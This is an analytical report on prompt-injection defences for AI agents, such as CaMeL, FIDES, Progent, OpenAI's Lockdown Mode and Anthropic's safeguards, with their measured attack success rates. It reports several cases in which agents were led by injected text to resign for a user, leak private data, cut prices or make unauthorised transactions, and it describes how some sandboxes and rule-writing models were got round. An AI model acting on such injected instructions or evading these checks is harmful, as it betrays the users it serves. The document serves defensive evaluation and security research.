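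CaMeL has no comparable proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in how it tracks information. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, so an observer can learn from the unchanged value. CaMeL also retries programs that fail, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks require a program with a particular structure. An attacker who can only send an email does not write the program, so these leaks are probably much harder to exploit than an ordinary injection.

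Badly written policies are a more everyday problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that several information flows can each be permitted and together cause a leak. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for covering only one moment at a time, which makes it hard to write rules about a sequence of actions. An agent can also judge badly under a correct policy. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its amount alone, without opening the description, and changed the password. This broke no policy because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

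The CaMeL paper acknowledges that a user tired of constant approval requests may approve an action that the software would have blocked. Kolluri and colleagues reduce these requests by letting the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. However, a careless approval then authorises everything in the email.

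### The cost in completed tasks, computing and work

In its headline result, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have measured much larger losses of utility. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks when there was no attack. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks.

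Much of the difference may come from the model, since CaMeL needs one that can write correct programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough for local use. Without attacks, agents completed an average of 59.4% of tasks when undefended and 24.9% with CaMeL. With one model, 68% of CaMeL's programs could not run.

Costa and colleagues give a more detailed picture for FIDES. These are the shares of tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

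| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent makes it nearly useless for Slack, because once it reads an untrusted message, it must treat everything afterwards as untrusted. FIDES restores some of the agent's usefulness by hiding untrusted text in variables. Many of its remaining failures are deliberate, because the policy forbids what the user asked for. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures are the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and a stronger model makes fewer. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of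 41%.

In return, the policy checks stopped all the attacks, by Costa and colleagues' count, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. AgentDojo's software counted three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected cases like these and excluded them, partly because the policy permitted some of the attackers' goals, such as posting a Slack message with no link or confidential information. The guarantee therefore covers only what the policy forbids, and the user may object to more than that.

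Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair because a careful company makes such an agent ask a person before every serious action. They therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent under that rule finished 24% of tasks alone, and FIDES finished 50%. A new version that tells the model about the policies, so that it can plan around them, finished 59%. Across all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

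This is a good argument for companies that already require approval for every serious action. It is weaker for products that let the agent act freely, because their users would find FIDES more restrictive. The experiment also assumes that people approve harmless actions and reject malicious ones, so it measures how often the agent interrupts them but not how well they decide.

The amount of computation these designs need depends heavily on the task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In Xu and colleagues' tests of 15 models, CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent, partly because the models had to keep repairing faulty programs. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can cost far more to run.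 In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a set of 17 tasks for such agents cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results in advance, because CaMeL's planning model writes its program before any output exists. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this documentation a modest, one-time job. Labels and policies take more thought. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL in a new environment, which required writing policies for its actions and deciding which fields of each tool's results to trust. Someone has to repeat this work whenever a product gains a tool.

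### Progent and its adaptive test

Progent avoids some of this work by checking each tool call against rules instead of tracking where values came from. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, such as allowing email only to a particular address. Developers can write the rules themselves or have a language model write them for each request. They can also add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it, and *Progent* (2025) includes short code examples for doing so.

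Ordinary software enforces the rules, so the check is deterministic. But in the automatic version, a language model may also change the rules after the agent receives a tool's result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in that result may cause the model to loosen the rules. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate the model without having to break the enforcement software.

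In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out that developers had tested CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar defences mainly on fixed lists of attacks, the method that had made Spotlighting and many filters look strong. Progent's developers had also attacked its rule-writing model, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated this test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and rule-writer. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised.

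| AgentDojo suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Each rate is a share of the pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, averaged over three runs. Progent withstood the attack, but the test was mild, because Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack by hand and did not use software to improve it. They suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why it did worse than the standard attack. In the workspace tests, the agent resisted every attack with or without Progent, so those results do not show whether Progent helps.

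Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, yet they say their result does not show that such defences can withstand a serious adaptive attacker.

Ma and colleagues also ran their automated attacker, AutoDojo, against Progent and a related defence, DRIFT. They developed the injections with one rule-writing or planning model and tested them with another, so they call the success rates a lower bound on what an attacker targeting the actual product could achieve.

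Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the rule-writing model is the weak point. Their main test used only AgentDojo's standard attack, but they had each of their 15 models write its own rules. At least one attack got past Progent with 14 of the models. Of 13,935 attacks against Progent, 676 succeeded (4.9%), compared with 16.7% against the undefended agents. Larger models did not do better. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate against Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. CaMeL let through only 20 attacks, 17 of them with a single model. Its planning model can write a program that fails, but it can't relax the policies, which people wrote beforehand.

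Their own system, CapLite, takes this further. Ordinary software derives the policy from the tools' descriptions, and an agent may send, pay or delete something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or item exactly. No attack succeeded, including two kinds designed to defeat CapLite. But when there was no attack, it completed only 28% of tasks, about half as many as the undefended agents. It would have to stop and ask about Bob's document, because the user gave neither Bob's address nor the file's name.

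These results come from agents whose tools each do one thing, such as sending an email. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the controls for some agents that use shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer. Neither Progent nor a CaMeL-style control measurably reduced the attack success rate on any of five models, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate under Progent rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations. One likely difficulty is that a shell can do almost anything, so software that permits its use can predict little about what will happen. A company should therefore test its own installation of such a defence, even if the published design has a security proof.

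### FIDES in Microsoft's developer tools

Microsoft has moved FIDES from research into developer tools. In May 2026, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's free toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service it owns, to add experimental FIDES support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. GitHub's connector for outside agents can now label the files and discussions it returns.

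GitHub needed this because of a known attack in which a stranger posts a bug report in a public project, with instructions to copy data from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the report, fetches the data and posts it in public. With FIDES, the software marks the bug report as untrusted and the private data as private, and an agent that has read both can't post publicly without approval. Agents can still work without interruption on projects that are all public or all private.

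Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and developers must switch it on. In Copilot CLI it covers only selected tools from GitHub's connector. To add another supplier's tools through Microsoft's labelling software, a developer must specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy. Agent Framework currently treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a web search tool gets no protection from the pages it returns. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Doing so would be safer but would block more legitimate actions until developers had labelled all their tools.

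## OpenAI's browser agent and Lockdown Mode

FIDES lets an agent read a stranger's text and then restricts what the agent may do. This approach is hard to apply to a web browser, where strangers wrote nearly everything the agent reads and the user wants it to act on much of it. OpenAI relies heavily on training its browser agent's model to ignore injections. It also offers Lockdown Mode for people who handle especially sensitive data. In this mode, ordinary software turns off features that could leak the data.

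### ChatGPT Atlas at launch

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. The AI search company Perplexity already had a browser called Comet, and Google had added Gemini to Chrome. Atlas has an agent mode in which ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. If the user is logged in to a mailbox or a bank, the agent can act there, so a prompt injection on an unrelated web page could reach those accounts.

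Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reports the safeguards that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described at launch. The company had red-teamed the browser extensively, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. Users could choose a logged-out mode, which gave the agent no access to their accounts, and Watch Mode helped them follow what the agent was doing on sensitive sites. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

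Logged-out mode is the strongest of these safeguards because an agent without the user's credentials can't open the user's mailbox, whatever instructions a web page contains. But this mode also rules out many of the tasks people want a browser agent for. Watch Mode allows those tasks but depends on the user's attention. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times, and asked OpenAI to explain its other protections in detail.

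Outsiders demonstrated weaknesses within days. One person built a web page whose buttons secretly replaced the clipboard's contents when the agent clicked them. A user who later pasted what they thought they had copied could end up on a phishing site. Watching the agent would hardly have helped, because clicking a button looks normal and the harm would come later. Other researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

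Atlas's competitors had similar problems. Brave, which makes a rival browser, had found that Comet could follow commands hidden in a web page or a screenshot. Another AI browser, Fellou, could follow a malicious page's commands just because the user visited the page.

### An attacker that practises in a simulator

Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI updated it to resist a new class of prompt injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI found these injections using a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent.

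Within a single attempt, the attacker can also practise:

1. It writes an injection intended to make the agent do something harmful, such as send an email or move money.
2. It passes the injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before it commits to a final version.

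The attacker learns far more from the record than whether the attempt succeeded. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones. The company hopes this advantage will help it find attacks first.

OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning to train the attacker. First, reinforcement learning can work with rare and delayed rewards. A harmful task may take the agent many steps, and the attacker may get a success or failure signal only at the end. Second, the attacker is built on OpenAI's most capable models, so it should improve as they do. Third, the company can use more computing power to search for more attacks, and the process resembles how human attackers learn from failure.

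OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The calendar attacks in Google's tests of Gemini needed only one extra tool call.

In one example OpenAI published, an attacker places an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

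When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also study the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or the safety instructions added to the prompt. OpenAI then releases the retrained model, and all Atlas users had it by the time of the December post. If the company sees criminals using a new technique, it can have the attacker imitate it and then repeat the cycle.

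The post doesn't report the attack success rate for Atlas before or after the update, how many attempts the attacker needed, or whether the retrained agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. Adversarial training can look more effective than it is, as with Gemini 2.5. To judge the Atlas update, readers would need to know how often a new attack succeeded against the retrained agent.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that automated red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. He wanted clearer limits on what such agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

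OpenAI's advice to users partly addresses this. The company suggests using logged-out mode where possible, reading confirmation requests carefully, and giving the agent specific instructions instead of telling it to review all emails and do whatever is needed. The AutoDojo experiments support the last suggestion, since open-ended requests were easier to attack.

### GPT-Red and the first success rates

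In July 2026, OpenAI published more figures, for a later attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training this attacker and several defending models at the same time. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, so they could not succeed by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

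OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, using a copy of an earlier public contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. By contrast, humans had beaten the automated attacker in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but GPT-Red was clearly a strong attacker.

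GPT-Red also attacked a working product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. It first practised on a simulation of the agent, then used what it had learned on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The result supports the concern that attackers can practise on a copy of a product and make few visible attempts on the real one.

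OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the new series. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

A browser agent mainly has to resist indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several exchanges and limited in handling injections hidden in images. Both gaps matter for a browser agent, which constantly encounters images and may work through many pages.

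### Scores for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over the model's responses to attacks. The attack success rate per attempt thus fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries would fall from 98% to 19%, which is a large gain but still a high risk for a mailbox full of confidential files.

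These tests came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. A high score is therefore better evidence of resistance to this kind of attacker than to unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, provided an outside check using 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026. The attacks targeted agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the attackers' goals, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

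If each of the 15 attempts had succeeded at the 0.21% rate from OpenAI's own test, the figure would have been only about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist. They were also set before the test, so an attacker who adapted to GPT-6 Astra might succeed more often. Both tests show that the model improved substantially, but neither measures the risk for someone using a browser.

The result also depends on which model a product uses. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, its failure rate on indirect attacks is nearly 14 times that of GPT-6 Astra. A company that looked only at the direct score would see no difference between the two models, since GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.99%.

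OpenAI has since released newer models, covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The GPT-6 scores may not apply to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found the new models' resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted how they handle high-risk requests. This finding concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but it shows that a new version can lose some of its predecessor's resistance.

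The September card also tests whether agents avoid harmful mistakes in realistic work, such as sending a message to the wrong person. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to ask the user before acting. These are some of the shares of tests that ended badly:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
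|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with payments, but had no measurable effect in stopping GPT-6 Astra from disclosing data. The model itself determines when the policy applies, and Microsoft's red team has exploited this arrangement in other agents.

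### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is designed to stop stolen data from leaving even when an injection succeeds. Of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, it leaves private data and untrusted content in place and removes ways to send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic.

Web browsing shows how this works. Opening a live page can leak private data through the page's address, as in CoSnitch. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Where OpenAI can't give a strong guarantee of this kind, it turns the feature off. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these effects:

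| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload images and generate new ones |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Cannot use the network |
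| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can read those the user uploads |
| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Network access unchanged |

Lockdown Mode turns off Atlas's agent mode rather than making it safer to use with private accounts, so people who want an agent give up a lot by enabling it. It suits someone who wants to discuss confidential documents with ChatGPT and can do without current web pages. Even then, an injection in an uploaded file can make the answer wrong.

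OpenAI announced the Lockdown Mode setting on 13 February 2026 for organisations using ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare or Teachers plans. It intended the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. Administrators assign people to Lockdown Mode and choose which connected apps they may use, and which actions within those apps.

On 4 June, OpenAI began extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves. These users turn it on in their own settings. They have no administrator to choose their apps, so the software blocks any live access to outside services, or changes made through apps, that would conflict with Lockdown Mode's protections. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient, but they may be most tempted to do it when a task needs both private data and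 the live web, which is when the protection matters most.

In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps that can write or post where an attacker might see it, so much depends on the administrator. OpenAI warns against allowing apps to do this. An agent that can comment on a public project, for example, can leak data there without opening a web page.

The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. One appears, with an explanation of the risks, when a developer gives Codex internet access. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that the company offers labelled features outside its standard warranties and that users should turn them on only if they accept the additional risks. The labels give users useful information but also leave them with more of the risk. Few users can estimate how likely an injection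 is, particularly when the label doesn't give an attack success rate.

OpenAI said in an earlier version of its FAQ, quoted by The Decoder, that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", though its impact could grow. On its current help page, OpenAI describes prompt injection as a known risk whenever an AI system processes untrusted content.

### The bypass through page previews

On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the flaw to a feature that previews a web page inside ChatGPT when a conversation contains the page's code.

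Such code could be malicious, so ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox that blocks it from reading the application's stored data and from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. But a flaw in the sandbox let a page open a pop-up window that was free of these restrictions and could send out data from the conversation. In ChatGPT's desktop application, this could happen without a click. An attacker could deliver the page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can publish). The pop-up could also show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the user to install malware.

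About a week earlier, Parameter Labs had disclosed another flaw in the same preview component. An attacker could publish a malicious conversation and send someone the link. If the recipient opened the preview, the attacker's code ran with access to that person's logged-in ChatGPT session and could take over the account. Check Point confirmed that the two flaws were different. The account takeover is a conventional web attack and does not require the model to follow a malicious instruction.

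The sandbox that Check Point bypassed was also outside the model. Better training might have stopped ChatGPT from writing a malicious page in response to an injection, but it could not have fixed the sandbox. A shared chat can also already contain the malicious code, so that the model is never asked to write it. Customers therefore cannot use high scores against GPT-Red to judge whether a product has this kind of flaw.

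The case weakens the argument for deterministic limits less than it may seem to, because the rule that data must not leave was sound but OpenAI failed to enforce it everywhere. Its browsing restriction controlled requests from its own network, but a preview runs in the application on the user's device, which can send its own requests. Microsoft's list of approved sites had a similar gap in EchoLeak.

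This kind of flaw is also easier to fix permanently than a weakness in the model. Once engineers correct the sandbox's permissions, that pop-up fails every time, whereas some attacks will still succeed against a model that resists 99.79% of them. Finding the flaw takes ordinary application security work. Engineers have to list every component on the user's device and the company's servers that can display content, run code or open a connection, then turn on Lockdown Mode and try to send harmless test data out through each one.

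One such review is unlikely to be enough. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described another leak, from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. That environment was supposed to have no direct route to the internet, but the researchers found one, and a single malicious prompt could cause a user's messages and uploaded files to be sent out through it. OpenAI's help page now warns that data may still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Each feature added to ChatGPT can create another route, so engineers need to repeat the tests before every release.

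## The attack rates Anthropic publishes for Claude

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for several kinds of agent, including browser agents. The rates have fallen sharply since August 2025, but Anthropic has changed its tests repeatedly, so some of the comparisons readers are most likely to make are wrong.

### From the browser preview to Fable 5.1

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser. When Anthropic previewed it in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, in a test with 123 cases.

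Three months later, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 against a stronger attacker, software that combined injection techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each simulated environment. It succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards helped more than the new model did, reducing the rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% on its own to 1.9%. Anthropic still described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

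Later figures come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. They cover coding agents, browser agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen (computer use). They also cover two probabilistic safeguards: probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

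The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and auto mode in the browser tests from July 2026 on. Where a card reports results both with and without extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), the table uses the results with extended thinking.

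| Published | Model | Surface | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Browser | Not stated | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Probably 14 | 200 | 17.8% (11) | (8) |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
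| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Coding | 40 | 200 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
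| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

The July rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September rows from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Comparisons within one card are the most reliable because the models were tested the same way. Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces.

Comparisons between cards are much less reliable. Opus 4.8's browser attack rate was 31.5%, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5, but professional red-teamers had supplied new attacks by then, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was worse. Anthropic did acknowledge one real decline, saying that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings.

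The two coding results for Opus 5 are also easy to misread. The same attacker, on the same 40 scenarios, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in the July card and 2.68% in the September card. The rate rose mainly because the September tests were the first to include a safeguard against users who want help with hacking. Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that look for requests related to hacking or biology, and when the hacking classifier is triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1, so the 9.26% in Fable 5.1's row mostly measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

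Gray Swan, which supplies the attacker, also found that in its earlier tests, runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In the corrected tests, which also include fallbacks, Opus 5 without thinking had a computer-use attack rate of 3.57%, about nine times the 0.39% in the July card.

Anthropic has released newer models since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the topics of its card. Because Fable 5.2 has replaced Fable 5.1, the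 older model's rates should not be carried over to it.

### Why surface and persistence change the result

In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat contrasted two sets of results from the system card for Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a computer-use test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

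If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would have succeeded in practically every scenario. The percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If there were 14, the overall rate of 17.8% averages three scenarios in which all 200 attempts failed and 11 in which about 23% of attempts succeeded.

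An older Gray Swan benchmark shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the reported figure, and 99% after 100, well above it.

Persistence therefore matters less than the simple formula implies for a company whose agent does work like the hard scenarios, and much more for one whose agent does work like the easy ones. A company can't tell from an average which case applies to it.

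The surface matters partly because it determines what an attacker can reach. A browser agent reads strangers' text on every page and, as Anthropic notes, can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. A coding agent that works on one project with a few tools gives an attacker fewer openings and fewer actions to exploit.

But the safest surface depends on the test. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest at computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. Gray Swan's automated attacker did better against coding, where 9.26% of its attempts succeeded, than against computer use, where 0.07% did, largely because of the fallback to Opus 4.8.

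A model's ranking can change just as much between tests. In June 2026, Anthropic highlighted that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against the same model in 71 of 129 scenarios, but in only nine against the cheaper Sonnet 5. A buyer who chose Mythos 5 for its benchmark result would have had a more vulnerable browser agent if they ran it without safeguards.

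### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

The most widely noticed result in the July card was Opus 5's attack success rate of zero in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal but noted that it held only with auto mode on.

Each of the 129 scenarios was a simulated environment that Anthropic had kept out of training. The attacks reached the model through screenshots or page text, and software checked whether the injection had worked. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all.

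Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts worked. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

The results for other models are better evidence that auto mode works, because more attacks succeeded against those models without it. In this test, about 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and one with auto mode on. For Mythos 5, the number fell from about 383 to none.

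By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 129 scenarios give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed. The calculation uses the number of scenarios, not the 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario tend to succeed or fail together and so aren't independent. Using attempts would give a bound of 0.23%.

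Even 2.3% is only a rough guide, because future attacks may not resemble those in the test. In July, Anthropic called the browser test adaptive. The September card describes a version with 110 scenarios more precisely, saying that the attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic then applied them to newer models. On that description, nobody revised the attacks after seeing auto mode block them. An attacker who did could succeed more than 2.3% of the time, and no statistical formula can estimate how much more.

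The difference can be large, as in the coding tests. For the September card, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, while the 40 scenarios stayed the same.

| Model, with thinking | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
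| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

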